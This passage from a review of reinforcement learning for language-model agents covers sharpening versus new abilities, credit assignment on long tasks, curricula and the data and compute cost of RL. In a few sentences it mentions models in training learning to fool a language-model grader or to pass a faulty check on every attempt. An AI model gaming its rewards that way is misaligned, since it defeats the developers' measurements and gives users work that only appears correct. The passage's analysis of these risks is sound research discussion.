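Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, made a better-controlled comparison. They trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions, one by imitating expert searches and one by RL with a reward for the right answer. The agents could look up paragraphs with a search tool. On some questions the two necessary searches were independent. On others the second search depended on the first, as when an agent must find out who directed a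 film before it can look up the director's nationality. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100, that each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts:

| Type of question | Original model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions with dependent searches, RL solved nine that imitation missed, while imitation solved only one that RL missed. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. These results support the claim that RL is better at teaching an agent to use what it has just found out. They don't support the broader claim that RL generally carries over better to new tasks, because imitation did better on mathematics, which neither model had practised.

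How well the gains from RL transfer also depends on what changes between training and testing. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments included WebShop, ALFWorld and a simulated grid world called BabyAI. Within an environment, the models transferred well from easy tasks to hard ones. After RL on only easy WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

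Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training, but the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7. Some individual losses were larger, such as the fall in the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues found that training in several environments, either together or one after another, gave better overall results. They did not train comparable models by imitation, so the experiment shows that RL's generalisation has limits, but not whether imitation generalises better or worse.

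RL also shortened the smaller model's average attempt in BabyAI from about 10.8 turns to 4.2. An agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to make a mistake, so part of the improvement may come from shorter attempts rather than more reliable steps.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

The strongest challenge to RL is evidence that it may not teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained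 version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could explain this result, since a model that answers often enough will sometimes get a number right by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. They also found that the original models assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions the RL-trained models wrote. They concluded that RL had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, an effect researchers call sharpening. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, however, acquired new abilities.

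Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes an experiment by Karan and Du, who matched the performance of RL without further training by repeatedly resampling from the original model and favouring answers to which it assigned high probability.

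One reason for sharpening is that a model learns nothing from RL on problems it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find those the model could barely solve or could not solve at all. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied ordinary GRPO, and repeated the process for three rounds. Averaged over five models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8 points.

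That is a large improvement for a handful of teacher solutions, and it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a stronger model's solutions can add abilities. The result suggests that imitation can supply a missing method and RL can then make the model use it more often. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reviews related experiments in which models learned individual skills by imitation and learned to combine them by RL. It also cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before RL, once the reward gave credit for partial progress.

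RL may affect agents differently from models that answer in one go. *KARL* (2026) describes agents trained by RL to find and use information. Their best score among k attempts rose at every value of k tested, and they solved some problems that they had never solved before. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that RL expands what agents can do, because their RL-trained agent solved 81 of the questions with dependent searches, compared with 77 for the original model.

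That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The RL-trained agent solved five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original model solved. On mathematics, which RL had not covered, each model solved three problems that the other missed, so some exchange of this kind happens by chance. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. If RL raises that chance to 5%, the model will fail all 64 only about 4% of the time, and the problem then appears newly solvable even though the original model could already solve it. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to RL making the original model use its more successful strategies more often.

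On long tasks, the distinction between sharpening an existing ability and adding a new one is partly lost. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task in about 0.08% of attempts and has only a 5% chance of doing so at least once in 64. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the agent completes 36% of attempts. The original model could already do every step, but the agent can now do a task that was practically out of its reach. This may be why sharpening looks more like a new ability in agents than in mathematics, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

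### What sharpening does for reliability

A gain in reliability can be large and still barely change pass@k. Suppose RL raises an agent's success rate on a task from 30% to 90% per attempt:

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| At least one success in 16 (pass@16) | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| Eight successes in 8 (pass^8) | under 0.01% | 43% |

RL has barely improved pass@16. For work such as issuing refunds, where every attempt has to succeed, the improvement is very large, though even 43% may be too low.

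Increases of this size do occur on familiar tasks. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, RL in ALFWorld raised the larger model's success rate there from 26.6% to 92.0%. The 92.0% is an average over tasks of varying difficulty, so it can't be converted directly into pass^8. Gains from RL can also be far smaller, such as the 2.1 points in *What Broke & Why*.

Sharpening has a drawback when rare successes disappear. Suppose RL lowers the chance of solving a certain problem from 2% to 0.2%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts then falls from 73% to 12%. This matters little to someone who relies on a single attempt, because the model was nearly always going to fail, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who can check every attempt and needs only one valid proof. It also makes further training harder, because the chance that a group of eight attempts includes any success to learn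 from falls from about 15% to 1.6%.

Sharpening also makes wrong behaviour more consistent if the reward favours it. The calculation above assumes that a rewarded attempt is a good one. An agent that learns to pass a faulty check on every attempt is very consistent, but that consistency doesn't help its users.

### Silver and Sutton, and Karpathy's doubts

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the most ambitious case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard RL textbook. They argue that AI systems have already absorbed most of the useful data people have produced, and that copying people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. Their main example is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal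 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to go beyond the RL that developers now use, to agents that learn continuously over months or years. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a person's resting heart rate or exam results, rather than from a human judge's opinion of an action. Sutton went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that language models are the wrong starting point. He said they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world as a result of their actions, so they have no goal against which experience could correct them.

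Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RL terrible in an October 2025 interview with Patel, but added that the earlier alternatives were much worse. He objects that a single score reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. A person who had solved a hard problem, he said, would instead think back over which parts had gone well. He is also wary of using language models to grade individual steps, because a model in training can find answers that fool the grader.

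Karpathy partly agrees with Silver and Sutton. Earlier in 2025 he wrote that he was optimistic about letting models act in environments and learn from the results, but pessimistic about RL as the method. The analysis by Ross and colleagues supports the view they share, because it shows the value of practice in the situations a model's own actions lead to. It also partly supports Karpathy's doubts. DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert who supplies the right action in every situation the model reaches, and a single score at the end of an attempt is a much weaker substitute.

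## Finding successes and assigning credit in long tasks

An agent that learns from one score at the end of each attempt can't learn anything until some attempts succeed. On long tasks successes are rare, and when one occurs, the score doesn't show which of the agent's many actions were responsible. Researchers call the search for successes "exploration" and the problem of tracing a success to its causes "credit assignment."

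### How successes run out

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The table shows how often one attempt would succeed, and how often a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success:

| Steps in the task | Success in one attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | nearly 100% | 1.7 |
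| 50 | 7.7% | 72% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9% | 169 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.06% | about 28,500 |

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all 16 attempts fail. On 100-step tasks, this happens in about nine groups out of ten. Larger groups would help at this length, but not at 200 steps.

A slightly better agent would learn much faster. With a 97% chance of success at each step, it would complete 4.8% of 100-step tasks, and 54% of groups would contain a success. RL can therefore stall on a task that is only slightly too hard for the agent.

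Real tasks vary in difficulty and agents can repair some mistakes, so learning can begin from a low success rate. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 4.1% of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks with a plain prompt and 72.8% after GRPO. If every task had started with the same 4.1% chance of success, only about 28% of groups of eight attempts would have contained a success, and that would apparently have been enough for learning to begin.

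### One score for many actions

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. These errors average out over many attempts, because helpful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, but luck has a large influence when there are only a few attempts.

Take the eight attempts at the date bug again. Two succeeded, with an advantage of +1.73 each, and six failed, with −0.58 each. Suppose the agent also read an irrelevant file in four of the eight attempts, chosen at random. The total credit for reading that file depends on where it happened to occur:

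| Successes in which the agent read the file | Probability | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 21% | +2.31 |
| One | 57% | 0 |
| Neither | 21% | −2.31 |

The edit that fixed the bug occurs only in the two successes, so it gets +3.46, slightly more than the irrelevant file can get. If each attempt contains ten irrelevant choices like that one, the update strengthens about two of them by luck. With a hundred, it strengthens about 21, while the useful edit still gets +3.46.

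Zhang makes the same point using variance. The update sums one term per action, each multiplied by the same noisy score, so its variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. By this estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single answer, so averaging out the noise would take about 100 times as many attempts. The estimate is rough because it treats all turns as equally noisy.

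Training can also collapse into repetition. The 2025 RAGEN paper, which presents a system for training agents over many turns, calls this the echo trap. In Zhang's account, the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones, and the agent starts repeating itself. Repetition probably makes the problem worse, because similar attempts give GRPO less to compare.

### Changing only the length

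Long tasks tend to be harder than short ones in ways besides length. To isolate length, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that require different numbers of actions but the same decision rules and kind of reasoning. They used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. According to the *horizon length* entry in labindex, a research index, the main model was the small Qwen3-1.7B, and length in Sudoku was measured by the number of empty cells.

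Longer tasks alone made training severely unstable, which Kim and colleagues attribute to difficulties with both exploration and credit assignment. The summary published with *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two changes that stabilized training. One let the agent use higher-level actions that each cover several steps, and the other broke the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on the shorter versions of the tasks could often complete longer ones without more training. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the tasks again.

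In an ordinary Sudoku, more empty cells also make the next move harder to work out, so the comparison between lengths depends on how well the researchers controlled for this. The success of the higher-level actions is stronger evidence that length was the cause. Filling in several cells with one action leaves the puzzle just as hard to solve but reduces the number of decisions that share credit for the final score.

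*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports that, on Sudoku tasks that can be finished in 5, 10 or 15 actions, agents trained with GRPO gradually came to take more turns than they needed, while agents trained with a competing method stayed close to the shortest solution. Extra turns make the task longer and weaken the training signal. However, the GRPO agents also chose their actions more randomly during training, which may explain some of the extra turns.

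### Chains of school problems

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) makes long tasks by linking school-level word problems from GSM8K. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Her pay of $10 determines the price of a wallet in the next problem. The answer to that problem, $5, becomes the number of pages in a letter in the problem after it. The model sees the whole chain at once and is rewarded only if its final answer is correct. *R-Horizon* (2025) builds similar chains of dependent problems.

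The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five. They compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of computing power:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predicted from single problems | – | 68.5% | 56.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% |
| None, measured | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
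| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| All five lengths in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum multiplied accuracy on chains of four by 2.8. Training only on chains of five, where the model started at 3.6% accuracy, lowered its accuracy on those chains.

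The first two rows show that the simple model of compounding errors can be badly wrong. The untrained model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.06%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a long chain requires skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

Much of the shortfall appears as soon as a chain has two problems. If a correct final answer requires every earlier answer to be correct, the untrained model solved the second problem only 42% of the time after solving the first. The rates for the third, fourth and fifth problems were 57%, 33% and 53%, with no steady decline. The model may have been poor at using one answer in another problem, whatever the length of the chain. The curriculum raised the rate for the second problem from 42% to 68%.

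The curriculum also helped on some unrelated tasks. Accuracy on propositional logic rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the model trained on the curriculum outperformed the original even when each had 128 attempts. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can teach new abilities, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. The result could equally mean that the model became more reliable at solving each problem in the chain.

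### From exponential to polynomial cost

An agent that starts with an 80% chance of completing each step needs about 9 attempts for each success on a 10-step task, 87 on a 20-step task and 70,000 on a 50-step task. The number of attempts grows exponentially, by a factor of about nine for every ten extra steps, so it soon exceeds any realistic budget.

A curriculum avoids this by adding one step at a time. Suppose the agent has learned to complete the first 49 steps almost every time and gets the 50th right 80% of the time. It then succeeds on about 80% of its attempts at the 50-step task, so nearly every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. These differ mainly in the last step, so their scores also make it fairly clear which action to change.

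The agent has to master each step before moving on. To complete half of all 100-step tasks, it needs to get each step right about 99.3% of the time. Near that level, it fails at the new step only once in about 145 attempts, so the failures it needs to learn from are rare. For a task twice as long, the required success rate per step is higher, and the agent needs about twice as many attempts per update.

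The number of stages doubles as well. If each stage takes the same number of updates, the total number of attempts grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length multiplies it by four. Growth by a fixed power of the length is called polynomial. Motwani and colleagues prove in a simplified model that a curriculum makes the number of attempts needed grow polynomially instead of exponentially, and that rewarding every correct step would have the same effect.

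The proof assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps as it learns later ones. The condition that is harder to meet in practice is that the developer needs a version of the task at every length. Chains of school problems meet this condition by design, but a request to repair a large program has no obvious one-step version, so the developer would have to invent one.

### Training cost in logic puzzles

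Wang and colleagues measured how the amount of training a model needs grows with the depth of their logic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model with 4 billion parameters reads a list of facts and rules and decides which of four statements follows from them. The depth is the number of layers of reasoning between the given facts and the correct statement. For each depth, the researchers counted the training steps the model needed to solve 90% of new puzzles.

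The number of training steps was proportional to depth raised to a power, which fitted the data better than exponential growth in every setting. The exponent was 1.05 with only "if-then" rules, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training steps. It rose to 2.60 when the logic also included "and", "or", "not" and "for all", so doubling the depth multiplied the steps by about six.

The order of the puzzles mattered too. These results are for rules that use "if-then" and "and":

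| Puzzles used in training | Power | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually deeper | 1.33 | 2.5 times the training |
| All depths mixed | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Deepest only | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

Training on a mix of lengths worked reasonably well here, but in *h1* it ruined the model's performance on chains of school problems. That failure may therefore be partly due to the particular model or the short training run.

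These results are encouraging, but they don't address the exploration problem. With four statements to choose from, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and a group of 16 guesses contains a correct one 99% of the time, so almost every group includes a success however deep the puzzle is. An agent can't complete a hundred dependent actions by guessing, so the compute needed to train it directly on long tasks could still grow exponentially with their length.

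Training on deeper puzzles also extended what the models could do, but Wang and colleagues found that even the models trained at the greatest depths did little better than chance on puzzles about three times as deep.

### Predicting success along the way

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, see a general move from scoring attempts at the end to crediting individual steps. The oldest method is a learned critic, such as PPO's second network. An action gets credit if the critic's estimate of the final score rises after it, and blame if the estimate falls.

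Liu and colleagues tested whether such a critic can tell good actions from bad ones. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each one several times to see how well it turned out. Then they compared the results with the critic's ranking of the actions. The ranking was worse for actions further from the end of the task, and close to random for the earliest decisions, where a critic would be most useful in a long task.

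A poor critic can be worse than none. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PPO reached a success rate of 54.4% with a critic, well below the 72.8% that GRPO reached without one. *HiMAC* (2026) also describes critics for language agents as inefficient to train and prone to diverge when rewards are rare.

Liu and colleagues added a second output to the critic, an estimate of the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. If a search raises that probability from 40% to 65%, the search gets a credit of 0.25. If the next edit lowers it to 30%, the edit gets −0.35. The full method also passes some of the credit for later changes back to earlier actions. It gives the predictions more weight the more accurate they have recently been, and ignores them if they are no better than always predicting the average success rate. The method's success rates were up to 4.1 percentage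 points higher than those of the other RL methods in the comparison.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same point

Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation. In ALFWorld, for example, three attempts might reach a closed fridge, and the agent might open it in two and walk away in the third. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares how such attempts end to assign credit to each action. It adds this turn-level credit to the usual credit for the whole attempt and needs no critic.

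*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes published success rates on ALFWorld of 72.8% for GRPO and 86.7% for GiGPO, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its own experiments suggest that this gap overstates the benefit of turn-level credit:

| Credit used in training | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9% |
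| Turn level only | 84.6% |
| Equal mixture | 93.1% |
| Mixture adjusted for each action | 96.9% |

The model trained with only whole-attempt credit did almost as well as the published GiGPO model. It trained for up to 300 updates, and the researchers reported its best checkpoint, so differences in training and checkpoint selection may explain much of the original gap. The comparison within the table is fairer because every row used the same procedure. In that comparison, the two kinds of credit worked better together than separately.

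The adjusted mixture relies more on turn-level credit when the agent's response was unusually improbable, because such moments are thought more likely to be real decisions. Shuffling the adjustments among the actions in each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, so their placement seems to matter. But the main result comes from a single trained model, and a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

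GiGPO works only where situations recur, as they often do in a simulated house with a limited number of places and objects. In a programming task, however, two attempts soon have different edits in different files, and after that they may have no situations in common to compare.

### When denser credit misleads

Turn-level comparisons can rest on very few attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation that occurred in eight attempts. The agent took the same action in seven attempts, and six of those succeeded. In the eighth, it took a different action and also succeeded.

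Ignoring GiGPO's discount for delayed rewards, each of the seven successes gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The common action, which worked six times out of seven, therefore receives a total of −0.38, while the rare action, which worked the one time the agent tried it, receives +0.38. The turn-level credit favours the rare action on the basis of a single try. If that action really succeeds half the time, it would still have a 50% chance of looking perfect after one try.

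Such lopsided comparisons became more common as the agent improved, because it settled on preferred actions and tried the alternatives only occasionally. They rose from 9% to 28% of the recurring situations during training, and rewards began to fluctuate late in the run.

Li, Zhou and colleagues correct for this by pulling the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average for the situation, and by giving turn-level credit less weight in situations where the choice of action explains little of the variation in outcomes. In the example, the choice explains about 2% of the variation, so the turn-level credit would keep at most 2% of its weight.

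With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these corrections raised GiGPO's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Knowing the outcome often makes it easier to see which actions mattered. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful end of an attempt and measure the probability it then assigns to each of its earlier actions. An action gets more credit than normal if its probability is above the average for that attempt, and less if it is below. If the average is 0.4, for example, an action at 0.6 gets 1.5 times the normal credit and an action at 0.2 gets half.

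The method adds this hindsight credit to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt. It removes negative hindsight credit from successful attempts so that a useful action isn't penalized just for looking odd. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from plain GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop.

A model can assign an action a high probability in hindsight even if the action didn't cause the success. For example, a model with a pointless habit may still rate the habit as sensible afterwards. Using hindsight also requires a success, so it can't help with the nine in ten groups that contain none.

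### Rewards for individual steps

Another approach gives each step its own reward. SPRO, a method for training models on reasoning problems, removes one step from a solution and measures how much the chance of reaching the correct answer falls. If it falls from 80% to 50%, the step's reward is 0.3. According to Zhang, the method made training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO.

This is harder to do for an agent, because removing an action changes everything the environment returns afterwards. The agent's record may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Suppose an agent restarts a server only when a hidden fault is present, and every attempt succeeds. The restarts may have prevented failures or been unnecessary. Zhang proves that in cases like this, the record isn't enough to determine even whether an action helped or did harm.

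The reliable way to test an action's effect is to restore the environment to the moment before the action, try an alternative, and continue to the end in both cases. Zhang proves that the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the effect, provided the two sets of continuations are otherwise the same. If six out of ten continuations succeed with a certain edit and three out of ten succeed without it, the edit seems to raise the success rate by about 30 percentage points.

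Testing all 64 turns of an average SWE-bench attempt this way, with ten continuations for each of two actions per turn, would take 1,280 partial attempts. Some environments can't be restored, for example after the agent has sent an email. A developer can have another model grade the steps instead, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's grades.

### Fewer actions and shorter attempts

Better credit assignment doesn't help an agent that never succeeds. The higher-level actions and subgoals that Kim and colleagues tested also help with this problem, because the agent has to get fewer things right before it receives a reward. If a developer divides a 100-step task into ten equal subgoals and rewards each one, an agent with 95% accuracy per step reaches the next subgoal about 60% of the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from.

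Bundling steps into one action, sometimes called a macro-action, is less certain to help. It makes successes more common only if each macro-action is more reliable than the sequence of steps it replaces, perhaps because a tested program carries it out. If a macro-action is just ten ordinary steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the agent completes it 60% of the time and completes ten in a row 0.6% of the time, the same as without bundling. If the agent instead completes each macro-action 95% of the time, it succeeds at the whole task 60% of the time. In either case, bundling makes credit assignment easier because there are ten decisions to judge instead of a hundred.

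An agent can learn the bundles instead of having a person design them. *HiMAC* divides the agent into a planner, which sets intermediate goals in ordinary language, and an executor, which acts to reach them. RL trains both so that planning and execution improve together.

The agent in *KLong* (2026) faces tasks that can take more than 12 hours. Before RL, it learns to imitate thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These attempts are too long to train on whole, so *KLong* splits them into overlapping pieces. Every piece includes the beginning of the attempt, so the agent always sees the original task. Running full attempts throughout RL would be impractical, so *KLong* starts with a short time limit and lengthens it in stages.

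Lengthening the time limit during training resembles the curriculum of chained problems, but a chain of two school problems has a correct answer, while an agent stopped after the first hour of a 12-hour task has usually finished nothing. The shorter limit therefore helps only if unfinished work can earn part of the score. *KLong* builds its training tasks from research papers and writes a marking scheme for each, which probably makes partial marks possible. It describes the resulting training as more stable and more efficient. Since the agent also learned from a stronger model, *KLong* doesn't show that lengthening the limits would be enough for a developer without such a model to copy.

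### Short tests and long tasks

The evidence for most of these credit methods comes from ALFWorld, where an attempt is limited to 50 actions, and WebShop, where the usual limit is 15. The models tested have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Zhang says agent tasks in general take from 10 to over 100 turns.

The difference matters because exploration becomes a problem abruptly. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task 46% of the time, and more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Tests of that length show how well a method assigns credit when successes are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about a task on which the agent succeeds once in 169 attempts. Researchers can't calculate what would happen on such a task either, because Chen and colleagues find that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

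The companies with the most capable agents could fill part of this gap, but they publish few details about how they train those agents. Their agents complete some tasks far longer than anything in ALFWorld. The companies may use methods like these at a larger scale, or they may rely on better starting models, carefully graded tasks and a very large number of attempts. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these matters most.

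## What reinforcement learning costs in data and computing power

A developer whose agent rarely succeeds can run more attempts, but each attempt takes time and computing power, and the model may learn very little from the score. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of computing than next-word prediction does.

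### How much information a score contains

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that was easy to predict contains less. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail score contains on average this many bits:

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time gets 6.6 bits of information from each success, because successes are so rare, but only about 0.015 bits from each failure. Since most attempts fail, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

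| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 12 |

In the last row, an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time gets as little information from each attempt as one that almost always fails. Ord points out that this could make it hard to train agents to succeed more than 99% of the time, as many practical uses require.

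A model trained on next-word prediction can learn from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model that knows nothing can learn at most that much from each token. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits, and late in training it is perhaps 3. As a check, Ord estimates that GPT-4's parameters can store about 30 trillion bits. He divides this by the roughly 10 trillion tokens in its training data and also gets 3 bits per token.

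A reasoning model uses more than 10,000 tokens to attempt a hard mathematics problem. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 on competition problems, and a version from May 2025 used 23,000. Ord guesses that the longer software tasks on which METR tested o3 take a million output tokens each. At 3 bits a token, next-word prediction would provide 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens and 3 million bits over a million tokens, whereas a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for either length. These ratios are somewhat higher than Ord's range, so his range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

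### Whether all bits are equally useful

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything it could from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, which contains more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He adds that much of the text on the internet is of little value, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

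The last point could be very important, because RL starts with a model that has already learned a lot. Suppose the model can generate 1,000 equally plausible approaches to a task, and one of them works. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits. At 0.08 bits per attempt, this requires at least 123 attempts, which is feasible. By comparison, learning the exact wording of a 100-token forum comment takes about 300 bits at the late-training rate, and may not help with anything else.

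Much of RL training does seem to go into choices of this kind. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training, and used a language model to sort the answers by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, and the trained model used one of them for all 16 answers.

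About 13% of the trained model's answers took an approach that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these approaches may have been new to the model, but 16 samples are too few to show that it could never have produced them before training.

An agent also receives much more information during an attempt than the score contains. For example, a failed test may print the line where the program crashed. GRPO doesn't train the model to predict that output, so the output affects the update only through the agent's later actions and final score. The one-bit limit therefore applies to learning from outcome rewards, not to learning from experience in general.

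Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite providing so little information because it teaches a narrow set of skills very well, with little benefit to other skills. DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for example, became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects new models to show fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

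Experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues partly fit this prediction. The researchers trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B with RL on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The small average gains that Xi and colleagues found outside the training environment are also consistent with the prediction.

Neither result shows that a lack of information is the cause. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions, which provides a signal at every token. Gemma then got worse on all the tasks outside mathematics. Next-word prediction may produce general abilities because its text covers nearly every subject, rather than because it provides more bits. In that case, RL on a wider range of tasks could also produce more general abilities, even with one bit per attempt.

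### Ord's estimate of the returns

The information argument doesn't show how quickly a model improves in practice, so Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses results that OpenAI has published about its own models. It starts from two charts that accompanied o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, as computing power grows by a factor of 100. The first chart varies the computing power used for RL, and the second varies the amount used for inference, which means running the finished model. More computing power for inference lets the model think for longer before it answers.

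| Computing power increased 100 times | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 20% | 80% | 30 points |
| RL | 33% | 66% | 16.5 points |

A tenfold increase in RL compute brings about half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, the factor by which RL compute must grow is the square of the factor for inference.

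The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much RL. A later chart from OpenAI shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and o3. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much RL. Small errors in reading a chart's slope change these estimates a lot.

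Ord also compares successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. The square rule predicts this, since the square of three is about ten. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This would also fit the rule if OpenAI had again used ten times as much RL, but Ord infers that increase without a published figure.

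Poor returns were not a problem while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. The table shows what happens as it grows, taking the cost of next-word prediction as 1:

| Cost of RL | Total cost of training | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
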